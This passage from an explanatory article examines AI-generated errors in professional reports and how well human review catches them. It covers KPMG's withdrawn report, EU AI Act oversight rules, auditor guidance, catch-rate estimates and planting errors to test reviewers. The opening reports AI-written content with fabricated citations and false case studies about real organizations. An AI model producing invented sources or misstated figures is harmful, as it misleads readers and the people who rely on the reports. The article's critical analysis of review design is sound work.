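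KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025 and later withdrew it. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 citations and found that only five accurately reflected real sources. According to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, some of the others were entirely made up, and some had garbled titles or authors. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), states that the report also included false case studies about real organizations.

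A made-up citation is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a reviewer only has to look up the title. These citations were not caught, which suggests that nobody checked most of them. A figure from the wrong account, period or scope is much harder to spot, so a review that misses false citations will probably miss these errors too.

These reports were not investment analyses, and there is no evidence that anyone lost money by relying on them. The closest case in financial analysis is the Founder Securities report, but nobody has confirmed that AI caused its error. Outsiders can check a published citation far more easily than a figure in a private credit memo, so the public cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are inside banks and funds.

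### Is mandatory review worth having?

Regulators increasingly rely on people to catch AI errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not those that write ordinary research reports on companies. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

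Audit regulators have so far issued warnings and guidance. The acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, said in December 2025 that overreliance on AI threatens auditors' professional skepticism, according to an opinion article in Accounting Today. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board held eight roundtables and chose to write non-authoritative guidance on using AI under its current standards. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* also reports a poll in which 66% of respondents saw an urgent need for a common global framework for AI in auditing.

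Even imperfect review removes a good share of errors. For the earlier report with 40 claims and a 2% error rate, the catch rates from the emissions experiment give these results:

| Reviewer catches | Chance that an error remains |
|---|---|
| 0% of errors | 55% |
| 31% (errors of definition) | 43% |
| 77% (wrong year or category) | 17% |

Readers therefore learn little from knowing that a person reviewed the report unless they also know how good the review was. These catch rates come from members of the public, and analysts may catch more errors. Reviewers also sometimes change figures that were correct.

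A weak review could be worse than none. Suppose a portfolio manager would catch half of the errors in an unchecked report, but stops looking once a reviewer has approved it. If the reviewer catches only 31%, then 69% of the errors get through instead of 50%. In a related finding, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment with bankers and human resources staff that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

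This is a reason to check fewer items, but thoroughly. A bank can have a credit officer work out the debt, cash, EBITDA and covenant limit from the filings before seeing the agent's figures, and leave background claims to automatic checks. Forming a judgment first doesn't guarantee that the officer will keep a correct figure, since the medical experts did so and still abandoned 38 correct answers. But it leaves a record of any disagreement, which a colleague can settle by checking the filing.

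A firm can also test its reviewers by planting errors in reports before review and removing any that remain afterward. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. The planted errors should include wrong periods and definitions as well as wrong digits. The firm also needs to count the correct figures that reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejected every figure would catch all 50 errors.
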